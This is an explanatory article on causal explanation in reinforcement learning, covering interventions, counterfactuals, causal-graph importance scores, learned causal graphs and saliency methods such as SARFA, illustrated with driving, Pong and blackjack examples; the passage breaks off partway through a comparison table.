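# Explaining causally how a reinforcement learning agent's perceptions affect its actions and outcomes

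## The agent, its observations, and what a causal explanation claims

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new observation. Over many rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. The result is a rule for acting, usually a neural network with so many weights that nobody can tell from them why the agent chose one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these choices. One branch studies the role of perception, such as which part of a camera image made a car brake, whether the car would have braked without it, and whether braking changed how the trip ended.

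A causal explanation implies a prediction about what would happen if someone changed the named cause. Many explanations do not imply such a prediction. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) objects that most methods in the field measure how strongly an input feature correlates with an action, which can single out a feature that is not the real cause.

### Once round the loop

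When a self-driving car approaches a traffic light, the *state* of the world is everything that affects what happens next: the colour of the light, the car's speed and position, a van approaching from the left, the grip of the road. The agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera frame or a list of sensor readings, rather than the state itself, and the observation may be wrong. Its *policy* turns the observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions from which the software draws one. If the car brakes, the world moves into a new state, the agent receives a reward, and the next observation shows a slower car closer to the line. An *episode* is a sequence of these steps from start to finish.

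The standard mathematical form is the *Markov decision process*, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma)$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of states and actions, $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a,s')$ is the expected reward for that transition. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state; how the car got there adds nothing. The *return* from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

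$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, two uneventful steps with reward 0 followed by a collision with reward −10 give a return of 0.81 × (−10) = −8.1. The *value function* $v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The *Q-value* $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not $\pi$ would choose it, and then follows $\pi$. Many agents take the action with the highest Q-value. When the agent receives observations instead of the full state, the process is *partially observable*. The policy may then need the whole history of observations and actions, since a single frame does not show how fast the van is moving.

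The form of an agent's observation affects how hard the agent is to explain. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Its observation lists up to 96 other road users over five time frames and up to 256 pieces of the local map, with the state of each traffic light attached to the piece of road it governs. Its actions are a steering rate and a jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. A second network then learns to reproduce the first one's driving from camera images alone. An investigator can flip the entry for a red light in the first network's input, but in the second network's input has to find the patch of pixels that shows the light before testing its effect.

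### Three links in one chain

Each pass round the loop runs from hidden state to observation, through the network to an action, and on to the next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the mechanisms as equations:

$$o_t = f^{o}(s_t, u^{o}_t), \qquad a_t = f^{\pi}(h_t, u^{a}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f^{s}(s_t, a_t, u^{s}_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far and each $u$ is a *chance term*: glare on the lens, the random draw between actions, the van driver's decision to speed up. Someone who asks for an explanation may mean any of three stretches of this chain.

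The policy computes actions from observations, so anyone who can run the network can test how perception affects action by feeding it altered observations. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tests driving policies by deleting a pedestrian from the input, separately re-lighting the scene as night, and measuring how far each edit shifts the path that the policy plans for the next 2.5 seconds. If a policy uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting, its path should shift a lot after the deletion and little after the re-lighting. As a check on the edits, an independent object detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images, in 8.5% after deletion and in 89.9% after re-lighting, so the deletion mostly worked and the re-lighting mostly left the pedestrian visible.

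An agent's actions affect outcomes through the environment, so inspecting the network cannot reveal what braking leads to. Finding that out takes a simulator, a learned model of the environment, or a great deal of data.

An agent's perceptions affect outcomes through its actions, but a perception can strongly influence an action without affecting the outcome. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a car that follows road signs giving the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right. A left turn would have led to the destination by an equally long route, so the sign determined the turn but did not affect the distance travelled. They therefore distinguish three things to explain. *Behaviour* is the agent's choice of action in a given situation. *Outcomes* are the measurable consequences of that behaviour, above all the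 expected return. *Predictions* are estimates of those consequences by the agent or an onlooker. The distance on the sign belongs with predictions, because the car ignores it but an onlooker can use it to estimate how much of the trip remains. Beechey and colleagues divide credit among features with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. They report that earlier work using the same rule did not clearly separate these three targets and did not explain outcomes.

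In the mid-1970s, builders of expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, were already explaining a conclusion by printing the rules that had led to it. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, framed the perceptual side of the problem early on with five questions: what the agent perceived, how that contributed to the action, why it did not lead to some other action, what change in perception would have led to another action, and how the perceived state affected the outcome. They found that research on perception relied on tools for interpreting classifiers, and they thought this natural, since at any single moment a policy maps an input to an output much as a classifier does. That reasoning applies to the questions about the action but not to the one about the outcome, because the outcome depends on everything that happens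 after the network produces its output. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers, still finds no agreed way of sorting the field, and notes that counterfactual explanations remain scarce in it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining at a traffic light

A *structural causal model* makes causal claims exact. It has four parts in the definition that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, adopt:

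- background variables $U$, which the model leaves unexplained;
- variables $V$, which it does explain;
- a function $v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$ for each variable in $V$, computing it from its direct causes $pa_i$ and its chance terms $u_i$;
- a probability distribution $P(U)$ over the background variables.

The arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left, never the reverse. Every Markov decision process can be written in this form. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats transition probabilities as the same kind of equation with the randomness hidden in the notation. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) shows that the conversion always works, including for partially observable processes.

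This small example uses invented numbers and has one step per episode. A driving agent approaches a traffic light that is red half the time. A green light always reads as green, but glare makes a red light read as green 4% of the time. The agent brakes if the reading is red and drives on if it is green. When the light is red, a crossing car is in the way 30% of the time, and if the agent brakes, there is a 10% chance that the road is slick and the car slides through. The reward is 1 for driving through on green, 0 for stopping, −1 for crossing on red without a collision, and −10 for a collision. At a red light, the average reward is therefore 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−10) = −3.7 for driving on and 0.1 × (−3.7) = −0.37 for braking.

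| | Reading is green | Reading is red |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: average reward in the logs, given this reading | 0.82 | −0.37 |
| Doing: average reward when someone sets the reading | −1.35 | −0.185 |
| Imagining: the one episode in which the car misread the light and crashed | −10 (what happened) | −1 (expected) |

*Seeing* is ordinary conditioning, written $P(y \mid x)$. Of all logged steps, 50% are true greens and 2% are reds that the camera misread as green, so the average reward given a green reading is (0.50 × 1 + 0.02 × (−3.7)) / 0.52, or about 0.82. From the logs alone, a green reading looks far better than a red one.

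*Doing*, or *intervention*, is written $P(y \mid do(x))$. It replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Forcing the reading to green regardless of the light lowers the average reward to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3.7) = −1.35, which is now the worse of the two. The order flips because a green reading in the logs was usually caused by a green light, whereas a forced reading gives no information about the light. The result also depends on which variable is set. Turning the light itself red, rather than the reading, gives about −0.50, because crossing traffic responds to the light and not to the agent's camera.

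Bareinboim and colleagues describe a similar gap in a stock-keeping process, where a manager's mistakes affect both the order and the next day's stock. In the records, a store that is empty and orders nothing is full the next day with probability 0.1. If an automated agent imposes the decision to order nothing, the probability is 0.82.

Driving data can mislead an agent in the same way. In Traffic-World, a toy environment in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), the light stays green in most recorded episodes. In some, the agent waits at a red light behind another vehicle, and in only a couple, it is first in the queue when the light turns red. An agent can do well on such data by copying the vehicle in front, without learning what a red light means. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, look for this kind of mistake, known as *causal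 confusion*, before an agent is deployed. They force a feature $f$ to a value $v$ in a chosen state $s$, written $do(f \to v; s)$, and run the policy from there to test whether it still performs well without the usual correlation.

*Imagining* concerns one episode that has already happened. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions a driver might ask: whether braking hard will avoid an accident, and, afterwards, whether braking hard prevented it. Only the second is a *counterfactual* question, and answering it takes three steps. Suppose the light was red, the reading was green, the agent drove on and the car crashed. The first step, *abduction*, is to infer the chance terms from what happened: there was glare, and there was a crossing car. The probability that the road was slick stays at 10%, because the agent never braked and the crash therefore provides no evidence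 about it. The second step, *action*, is to change one variable, here by setting the reading to red. The third, *prediction*, is to recompute everything downstream. The agent now brakes. With probability 0.9 the car stops and the reward is 0, and with probability 0.1 it slides into the crossing car and the reward is −10. The expected reward is −1, so the misreading lowered the reward by 9 in this episode. Averaged over all red lights, a green reading in place of a red one lowers it by only 3.33, because usually no car is crossing.

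Interventions and counterfactuals edit the equations in the same way but draw the chance terms from different distributions. According to *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), an intervention draws them from their original distribution $P(U)$, and a counterfactual draws them from $P(U \mid v)$, the distribution given what occurred. A table of transition probabilities is therefore enough for interventions but not for counterfactuals, because the chance terms have already been averaged out. *Look Back* (2026) likens the first task to a generative model, which produces a future from scratch, and the second to an editing model, which alters a recorded one. Counterfactuals require a stronger assumption, because different equations can yield the same transition probabilities but different counterfactual outcomes for the same episode.

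A counterfactual about the agent's reading can also be interpreted in two ways. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) notes that the standard procedure holds the background conditions fixed and overrides a law. One could instead keep the laws and ask what earlier circumstances would have produced a red reading. For example, a cloud over the sun would have removed the glare, but it might also have changed what the other driver did.

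### What the loop changes

An experiment on an image classifier can end once a researcher has altered a picture and recorded the new label, because the classifier has no next input. *From Features to Actions* (2026) distinguishes such static systems, which map one input to one output, from agents, which produce a trajectory of states, actions and observations and succeed or fail over the whole trajectory.

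The car is 20 metres from the line, moving at 10 metres per second. If the agent reads the light as green and drives on, then a second later the car is 10 metres away at the same speed. If the agent reads red and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the car is 12 metres away at 6 metres per second. Every later camera frame differs between the two runs, though the investigator altered only one. Feeding the remaining recorded frames to the policy would show how it responds to scenes the braking car would never have encountered. The length of the edit also matters. If the reading goes back to green after that second, the agent may speed up again and still cross on red, slightly later. The altered frame would then have changed the agent's action from driving on to braking, with almost no effect on the outcome.

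The same difficulty applies to explanations of the network's internals. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studies agents built on language models and notes that the distribution of inputs shifts at every step as the agent acts, so a method that locates a concept inside the network at one step may miss it later.

An investigator also cannot simply replay the rest of the world as recorded. The simulator in *DriveZero* starts from recorded traffic, in which some vehicles appear only partway through. Once the agent's car has left its recorded path, a vehicle that enters on schedule may appear in the space the car now occupies. The simulator therefore adds a late-entering vehicle only while the agent's car is within 5 metres and 0.35 radians of its recorded position and heading, and only if the added vehicle would not cause a collision.

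## Stating the question and drawing the causal graph

The question "why did the car brake?" is too vague to answer by computation. An investigator has to choose which result to explain, what to compare it with, which parts of the input to vary, and what to hold fixed. Different choices can lead to opposite but correct answers about the same agent.

### Outcome, contrast and units

The result to be explained may be the action, the probability of that action, its Q-value or the return of the whole episode. Saulières sorts methods partly by this choice, into those that explain a policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. It is easy to compute a score for the wrong target. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, tries to find the features that matter to an agent's decisions. It learns a model $s' = f(s,a)$ of the next state and scores each feature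 by how strongly the next state responds to it. On CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, the pole's angle scores highest, which agrees with the physics. But an agent that ignored the angle could get the same ranking, because the score is computed from the model of the environment and has no term for the policy.

The effect of a perception also depends on what it is compared with. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, note that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only if we specify what the input would have been instead. Suppose an agent brakes at 4 metres per second squared for a red light, at 3 for amber and not at all for green. The red light then accounts for 4 metres per second squared of braking compared with green, but only 1 compared with amber.

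Single pixels are rarely a good choice of unit, because changing one seldom has any effect. A traffic light, a pedestrian or the whole left camera is closer to what people ask about. Features that carry the same information need to be tested together. If two cameras both show the red light and the agent brakes when either does, blanking only one camera has no effect, so testing them separately makes both look irrelevant even though the decision depends entirely on them. Consecutive frames can mask each other's effects in the same way, so a stretch of time may be a better unit than a single moment.

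### Changing the reading, changing the world

Suppose feature $s_1$ affects feature $s_2$ in the world, and the policy $\pi$ receives both. An investigator who changes $s_1$ to $s_1'$ can do one of two things with $s_2$:

$$\text{direct effect} = \pi(s_1', s_2) - \pi(s_1, s_2), \qquad \text{total effect} = \pi(s_1', s_2') - \pi(s_1, s_2)$$

Here $s_2'$ is the value that $s_2$ would take if $s_1$ really were $s_1'$. The direct effect comes from changing only the agent's reading, whereas the total effect comes from changing the world and letting the agent read the result.

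Janzing and colleagues formalize this distinction by using separate symbols for an object's true features and the inputs given to the algorithm. To compute the effect of an input, the only causal fact they need is that inputs cause outputs. To compute a total effect, they also need to know how the true features affect one another. This requires a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects.

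Direct and total effects can differ greatly, as they do in the Atari game Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) trained an agent on lists of objects instead of pixels and converted its policy into a readable decision tree. The tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that the correlation between their vertical positions is above 99%. The ball therefore has little direct effect on the agent's action but a large total effect through the opponent's paddle.

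Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. This changed what the agent perceived but not the game, and scores fell to the level of random play, even for agents trained on pixels. Heat maps of those pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal the problem. Another variant changes the game itself by freezing the opponent after it returns the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) do this by overwriting the opponent's vertical position in the game's memory with its previous value whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. They argue that altering the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly in black-box agents, although the first clue here came from reading a decision tree.

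We need the total effect to learn how the agent responds to the ball in ordinary play, and the direct effect to learn whether it could handle a different opponent.

When the network under test is a model of something else, an input can directly affect the network's output without directly causing what the network models. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but selling ice cream does not cause drownings. They prove that a non-zero average effect on the prediction identifies a direct cause in the world if the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly, the independences in the data match the causal graph, no relevant variable is missing, and no input is a consequence of the outcome. Unobserved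 causes lead to false positives. This problem does not arise when testing what affects a policy network's action, because the network's output is the action. It does arise when an investigator fits a substitute model to recorded data and perturbs that instead.

### Total effects from an assumed graph

Wang and colleagues developed a procedure for measuring total effects on an action. They start from a graph with three kinds of arrow: between features within one state, from features to the action, and from one time step to the next. They treat the arrows within a state and between time steps as known, and assume that every feature of the state may affect the action.

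1. Learn a structural equation for each variable from recorded episodes, with the chance term added on: $V_i = f_i(Pa_i) + U_i$.
2. Recover each chance term for the step in question, by subtracting the predicted value from the observed one.
3. Add a small amount $\delta$ to one feature, keep the chance terms as they were, and recompute everything downstream, including the action.
4. Divide the change in the action by $\delta$.

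If $\tilde a^{(i)}$ is the recomputed action after a shift in feature $i$, the *action-based importance* of that feature is

$$w_t^{(i)} = \frac{\left|\tilde a^{(i)} - a_t\right|}{\delta}$$

In practice they compute this for a shift up and a shift down and take the average.

In a simplified version of their toy example, the action is $A = c_1 s_1 + c_2 s_2^2$, and $s_2 = c_{12} s_1 + u_2$. Let $c_1 = c_2 = 1$, $c_{12} = 2$, $s_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0.5$. Then $s_2$ is 2.5 and the action is 1 + 6.25 = 7.25. Raising $s_1$ by $\delta = 0.1$ raises $s_2$ to 2.7 and the action to 1.1 + 7.29 = 8.39, so the importance of $s_1$ is 1.14 / 0.1 = 11.4. If $s_2$ is held at 2.5, the action rises only to 7.35 and the importance is 1. A saliency-style score gives this second value because it shifts one input and holds the others fixed.

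The score is specific to this step because it depends on the recovered chance term, $u_2$. If $u_2$ had been 0, the same shift would have given 9.4. In their numerical test, Wang and colleagues set $c_2 = -2$, $s_1 = 0.5$ and $u_2 = -0.14$. The direct effect of $s_1$ is then +1 per unit, while the total effect for a very small shift is about −5.9. Raising $s_1$ therefore increases the action directly but decreases it more by the other route. The published score would be 5.9, because it takes the absolute value and so loses the direction in which the action moved.

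Action-based importance breaks down when an agent has only a few actions to choose from. A small shift usually leaves the choice unchanged and yields a score of 0, the same as for a feature with no path to the action at all. Wang and colleagues therefore add a *Q-value-based importance*,

$${}^{Q}w_t^{(i)} = \frac{\left|Q_\pi(\tilde s^{(i)}, \tilde a^{(i)}) - Q_\pi(s_t, a_t)\right|}{\delta}$$

where $\tilde s^{(i)}$ is the state after the shift has spread to the other features. This score moves even when the action does not, but it can single out a feature that the policy ignores. Their example is a one-step task with reward $100 s_2 + a s_1$, in which the features and the action all lie between −1 and 1. The best policy is $a = 1$ when $s_1$ is at least 0 and $a = -1$ otherwise, so $s_2$ plays no part in the decision. Take $s_1 = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Action-based importance is 10 for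 $s_1$ and 0 for $s_2$, as it should be. Q-value-based importance is 0.5 for $s_1$ and 100 for $s_2$. The downward shift in $s_1$ reverses the action and yet leaves the Q-value exactly where it was, because $(-1) \times (-0.05)$ equals $1 \times 0.05$. At $s_1 = 0.5$, the action-based score fails too, giving 0 for both features. Wang and colleagues recommend the action-based score by default and the other as a supplement.

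### A car, a field and a card game

Their braking car has to cover a fixed distance as fast as possible and stop at the end. Its state consists of its velocity, the distance travelled $X_t$ and the distance remaining $D_t = X_{\text{goal}} - X_t$. The policy accelerates fully while $D_t$ is greater than $v_{\max}^2 / (2e_{\max})$, the distance needed to stop from top speed $v_{\max}$ at maximum deceleration $e_{\max}$, and then brakes fully. (The printed formula swaps the two cases, but the accompanying text has them right.) The policy uses only $D_t$, so $X_t$ has no direct effect on the action. When the graph includes an arrow from $X_t$ to $D_t$, both variables get the same importance, which peaks at 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, when the car switches from accelerating to braking. The importance of the distance travelled at the previous step follows the same curve, shifted by one step.

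The previous velocity has an importance of 0 throughout, although it affects the car's position. Presumably its effect over one short time step is too small to carry the car across the switching point, which is again the weakness of action-based importance. $X_t$ and $D_t$ have equal importance only because the arrow runs from $X_t$ to $D_t$. Wang and colleagues justify this direction on the physical grounds that how far the car has gone determines the measured remaining distance. The data cannot confirm the direction, since each quantity is exactly the track length minus the other. If the arrow ran from $D_t$ to $X_t$, the importance of $X_t$ would be 0.

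In the irrigation example, a policy decides each day how much to water a crop, given humidity, crop weight and solar radiation:

$$\text{irrigation} = \frac{(\text{radiation}^2 - 0.4 \cdot \text{humidity})(1.6 \cdot \text{crop weight} + 0.2)}{0.6}$$

On a day with radiation 0.70, humidity 0.12 and crop weight 0.44, the irrigation amount is 0.67. The causal method gives humidity a higher importance than a saliency-style score does, because humidity also affects crop weight. The published equations suggest that this indirect effect is small. Humidity's direct effect on irrigation is about −0.60 per unit, and its effect through crop weight adds or subtracts a few hundredths at most. The causal graph is more useful for rainfall, which is not an input to the policy. Rain supplies 70% of the day's humidity, so its effect on irrigation is about 0.7 × (−0.60) = −0.42 per unit, which a test limited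 to the policy's inputs could not find.

In blackjack, the player either draws a card or stops. The player's total is central to this decision, but its action-based importance is 0 at most steps because one point more or less rarely changes the choice. Q-value-based importance gives more sensible results. It is highest for the ace at the two steps where the best move depends on whether the player has an ace that can count as 11.

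Wang and colleagues use the same game to trace influence across time. They join copies of the one-step graph end to end, change a feature at an early step, and follow the effect through to the action at step 4. Changing the player's total or the dealer's visible card has about the same effect at whichever earlier step the change is made. An extra point at the start is still there at the end because the method holds the chance terms, here the cards drawn, fixed. The effect of an earlier action, however, is smaller the further back it was taken.

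The largest test is Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state features. The causal and saliency-style scores were similar there except for position and angle, which also affect the action by changing whether the legs touch the ground.

### Where the assumptions give way

The chance terms can be recovered because the noise is assumed to be additive, but this assumption is often false. In the earlier traffic-light example, glare turns 4% of red readings green and leaves green ones unchanged. Code red as 1 and green as 0. A regression predicts a reading of 0.96 for a red light, so in an episode where the camera misread red as green, the recovered chance term is 0 − 0.96 = −0.96. If the light had been green, the regression would predict 0, and adding the chance term would give −0.96, a reading the camera cannot produce. The error arises because glare affects the reading only when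 the light is red, while an added term shifts the reading by the same amount for either color. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging over several possible values of the chance term or learning a more flexible generative model, but their experiments use neither method.

The size of the shift also affects the result. In the toy example, an upward shift gives a score of $11 + 4\delta$, and averaging it with the downward shift happens to cancel the $\delta$. It doesn't cancel for the braking car, whose action has only two values. The numerator is the same whenever the action flips, so a larger $\delta$ produces a lower peak spread over more steps. The figure of 0.502 therefore means little outside that experiment. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing scores computed with different shifts, and propose dividing by the highest score across all features and steps if a comparison is needed.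 They also concede that the method would work poorly on images, which have many variables that interact in complex ways.

A more basic objection is to the arrows within a single time step. In a Markov decision process, each feature of the new state depends on the previous state and action, so features of the same moment do not cause each other. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists "No simultaneous or backward edges in time" among its assumptions. This restriction is useful because time then fixes the direction of every arrow, so we only need to test whether each arrow exists.

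Wang and colleagues accept that the definition rules such arrows out, but reply that anyone who changes a feature by hand needs them, because without them the altered state may be impossible. For example, a car that has covered 60 metres of a 100-metre track has 40 left. Changing the 60 to 70 without changing the 40 would describe a 110-metre track.

That works well where one feature is defined in terms of another, as in this case, and reasonably well where the effect plays out between two observations, as with humidity and a day's growth. It fails where two features merely share an earlier cause. The Pong opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so its paddle now reflects where the ball was a moment ago. Moving the ball in the current frame leaves the paddle in place until a later frame. An arrow from ball to paddle within the frame would imply an immediate change in the agent's action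 that does not occur. Joining several time steps, as in the Blackjack example, gets the timing right without that arrow.

### Learning the graph instead

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns the graph from an agent's recorded behaviour, though experts still choose the features. In MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game, the features are counts of each type of unit on either side. For every pair of features $i$ and $j$, the software fits a model that predicts how much $i$ will change by the next recorded step, given $j$ and all the other features. The model is a sum of many small decision trees, called Bayesian additive regression trees. The software then estimates the effect of $j$ on $i$ by comparing the model's predictions for two values of $j$, by default the average and one standard deviation above it. If at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign,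 the software draws an arrow from $j$ to $i$.

Every arrow therefore runs from a present value to a later change. This meets the objection about simultaneous causes and allows feedback loops. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of features. Older algorithms such as PC and FCI, which test whether pairs of variables are independent given various sets of others, scale much worse.

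| Environment | Features | Accuracy, decision tree | Accuracy, CausalXRL | Seconds, PC | Seconds, FCI | Seconds, CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

The accuracy columns show how often each model predicted the agent's action, excluding steps where the learned graph gave the action no cause. High accuracy is weak evidence that the arrows are right. In Pong, the agent reads the opponent's paddle, but the ball would predict the agent's moves almost as well. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their graphs with known correct ones. They also have to assume that no unlisted variable affects both ends of an arrow. They added elapsed game time as a feature because events that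 tend to occur at the same stage of a game could otherwise look like cause and effect.

An arrow can also combine the rules of the game with the agent's decisions. In MicroRTS, the arrow from the number of barracks to the number of light units reflects both the rule that barracks can produce light units and the agent's decision to produce them. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour, not accounts of its internal computation, and say that handling hundreds of variables remains a challenge.

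In *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*, Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026) learn a structural causal model of the dynamics and reward in a simulated mobile phone network. They use it to explain why one action leads to a higher reward than another, and report that the model closely approximates the simulator.

An investigator with a simulator can also run experiments instead of inferring arrows from records. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to every action during an episode and observe the total reward. They use many such episodes to learn a single summary of the states and actions that best accounts for the differences in reward. The method needs no hand-drawn graph of the features, and they tested it on a pendulum and a table-tennis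 robot. They prove that if an exact summary exists, it is unique apart from its scale and zero point, but the proof again assumes additive noise. Because they shift the actions and never the observations, their experiments show which behaviour earns reward but not which observations led the agent to behave that way.

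## Mapping which parts of the input move the action, and testing the map

Saliency methods estimate how much a network's action scores change when part of the agent's observation changes. They either alter the observation and measure the effect, or calculate the effect of a small alteration. Each pixel, patch or object gets a number, usually shown as a heat map over the frame.

### Slopes, blurs and masks

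The cheapest method needs no altered frames. Close to a given frame $s_0$, the Q-value of an action is roughly a linear function of the pixels, which Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write as

$$Q(s,a) \approx w^{\top}s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is the slope of the Q-value with respect to one pixel's brightness. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes. Suppose a network's score for braking is $\min(1, 2r)$, where $r$ is the redness of the traffic light. At $r = 0.9$ the score is 1 and the slope is 0, so the map is blank at the light, even though removing all the red would lower the score to 0.

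Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of game-playing agents hard to interpret. One reason they give is that changing a frame along the gradient tends to produce an image unlike any real one. They removed information from one small region at a time instead:

1. Blur the whole frame $I_t$ with a Gaussian filter to get a second image, $A(I_t)$.
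2. Choose a pixel $(i,j)$ and make a mask $M$ that is strongest there and fades out over several pixels.
3. Mix the two images, so that the frame is blurred near $(i,j)$ and sharp elsewhere: $\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M) + A(I_t) \odot M$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.
4. Run the network on the mixed frame and compare its *logits* $\pi_u$, the raw action scores that it then converts into probabilities, with the original ones.
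5. Repeat at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the frame.

The score for each position is half the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2$$

This takes 256 extra runs of the network for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. Replacing the logits with the network's value estimate gives a separate map of what affects the agent's forecast of its return. The two maps can differ. In Space Invaders, the value map still highlighted an alien that the agent had just destroyed, while the policy map already highlighted the next target.

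Greydanus and colleagues alter only the current frame, but their agents remember earlier ones, so a region can score low because the network already has the information. As the ball approached in Pong, the policy map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Their explanation is that the ball and the opponent move by fixed rules, so the agent doesn't need to check them in every frame. When they shrank the memory vector by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, though they add that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

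Iyer and colleagues remove whole objects. Their software finds each object by comparing the frame with stored pictures and paints over it in the background colour. The object's score is $Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$, where $s_o$ is the frame without the object. The score is positive if the object raises the expected return and negative if the object lowers it, a distinction the squared score loses. The number of network runs grows only with the number of objects.

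### What to put in the gap

Removing part of an image means replacing it with something else. A grey square adds its own colour and edges, and Greydanus and colleagues note that it might make an image classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. Blurring adds less, but it leaves the middle of a large single-coloured area unchanged, so a map made by blurring can understate an agent's reliance on the colour of a wall. Painting over an object in the background colour works well on a plain background, if the software finds the object.

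A region's score also depends on what replaces it. Suppose an agent has learned to brake both for red lights and for lights that are out of order. Blacking out a red light gives a score near 0 because the agent still brakes, whereas turning it green would give a high score. A patch from another recorded frame looks realistic on its own but may not fit the rest of the image, for instance by putting a second ball on the screen.

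*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares RISE with methods that cover a single patch or blur a circle. RISE hides many random parts of the frame at once and calculates each pixel's importance from the combined results. Its random masks sometimes hide two redundant cues together, which a single patch can do only if the cues are side by side. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method avoids such choices, and ask researchers to report what replaced the hidden input along with the heat map.

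### When a change affects every action

In a chess position that Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, analyse, White's best move traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but taking it off the board changes the value of every move, so object masking and blur-style scores mark it as important. Their method, SARFA, looks for effects specific to the chosen action $\hat a$. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1 and measures how much $\hat a$ loses when a feature disappears, turning state $s$ into $s'$:

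$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

An equal change in all Q-values cancels out here and gives $\Delta p = 0$. SARFA then computes shares among the remaining actions only, $P_{\text{rem}}$, and measures how much these shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The saliency is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity score $K$:

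$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}\left(P_{\text{rem}}(s') \,\|\, P_{\text{rem}}(s)\right)}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In this invented example, a car approaches a red light in the rain. Rain lowers the value of every action by 1, a painted stop line makes braking more useful, and the red light makes it a bad idea to keep driving. The squared change uses the Q-values as logits.

| Feature removed | Q-values: brake, change lane, drive on | Best action | Object masking | Squared change | SARFA |
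|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, −4 | Brake | | | |
| Rain | 3, 2, −3 | Brake | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
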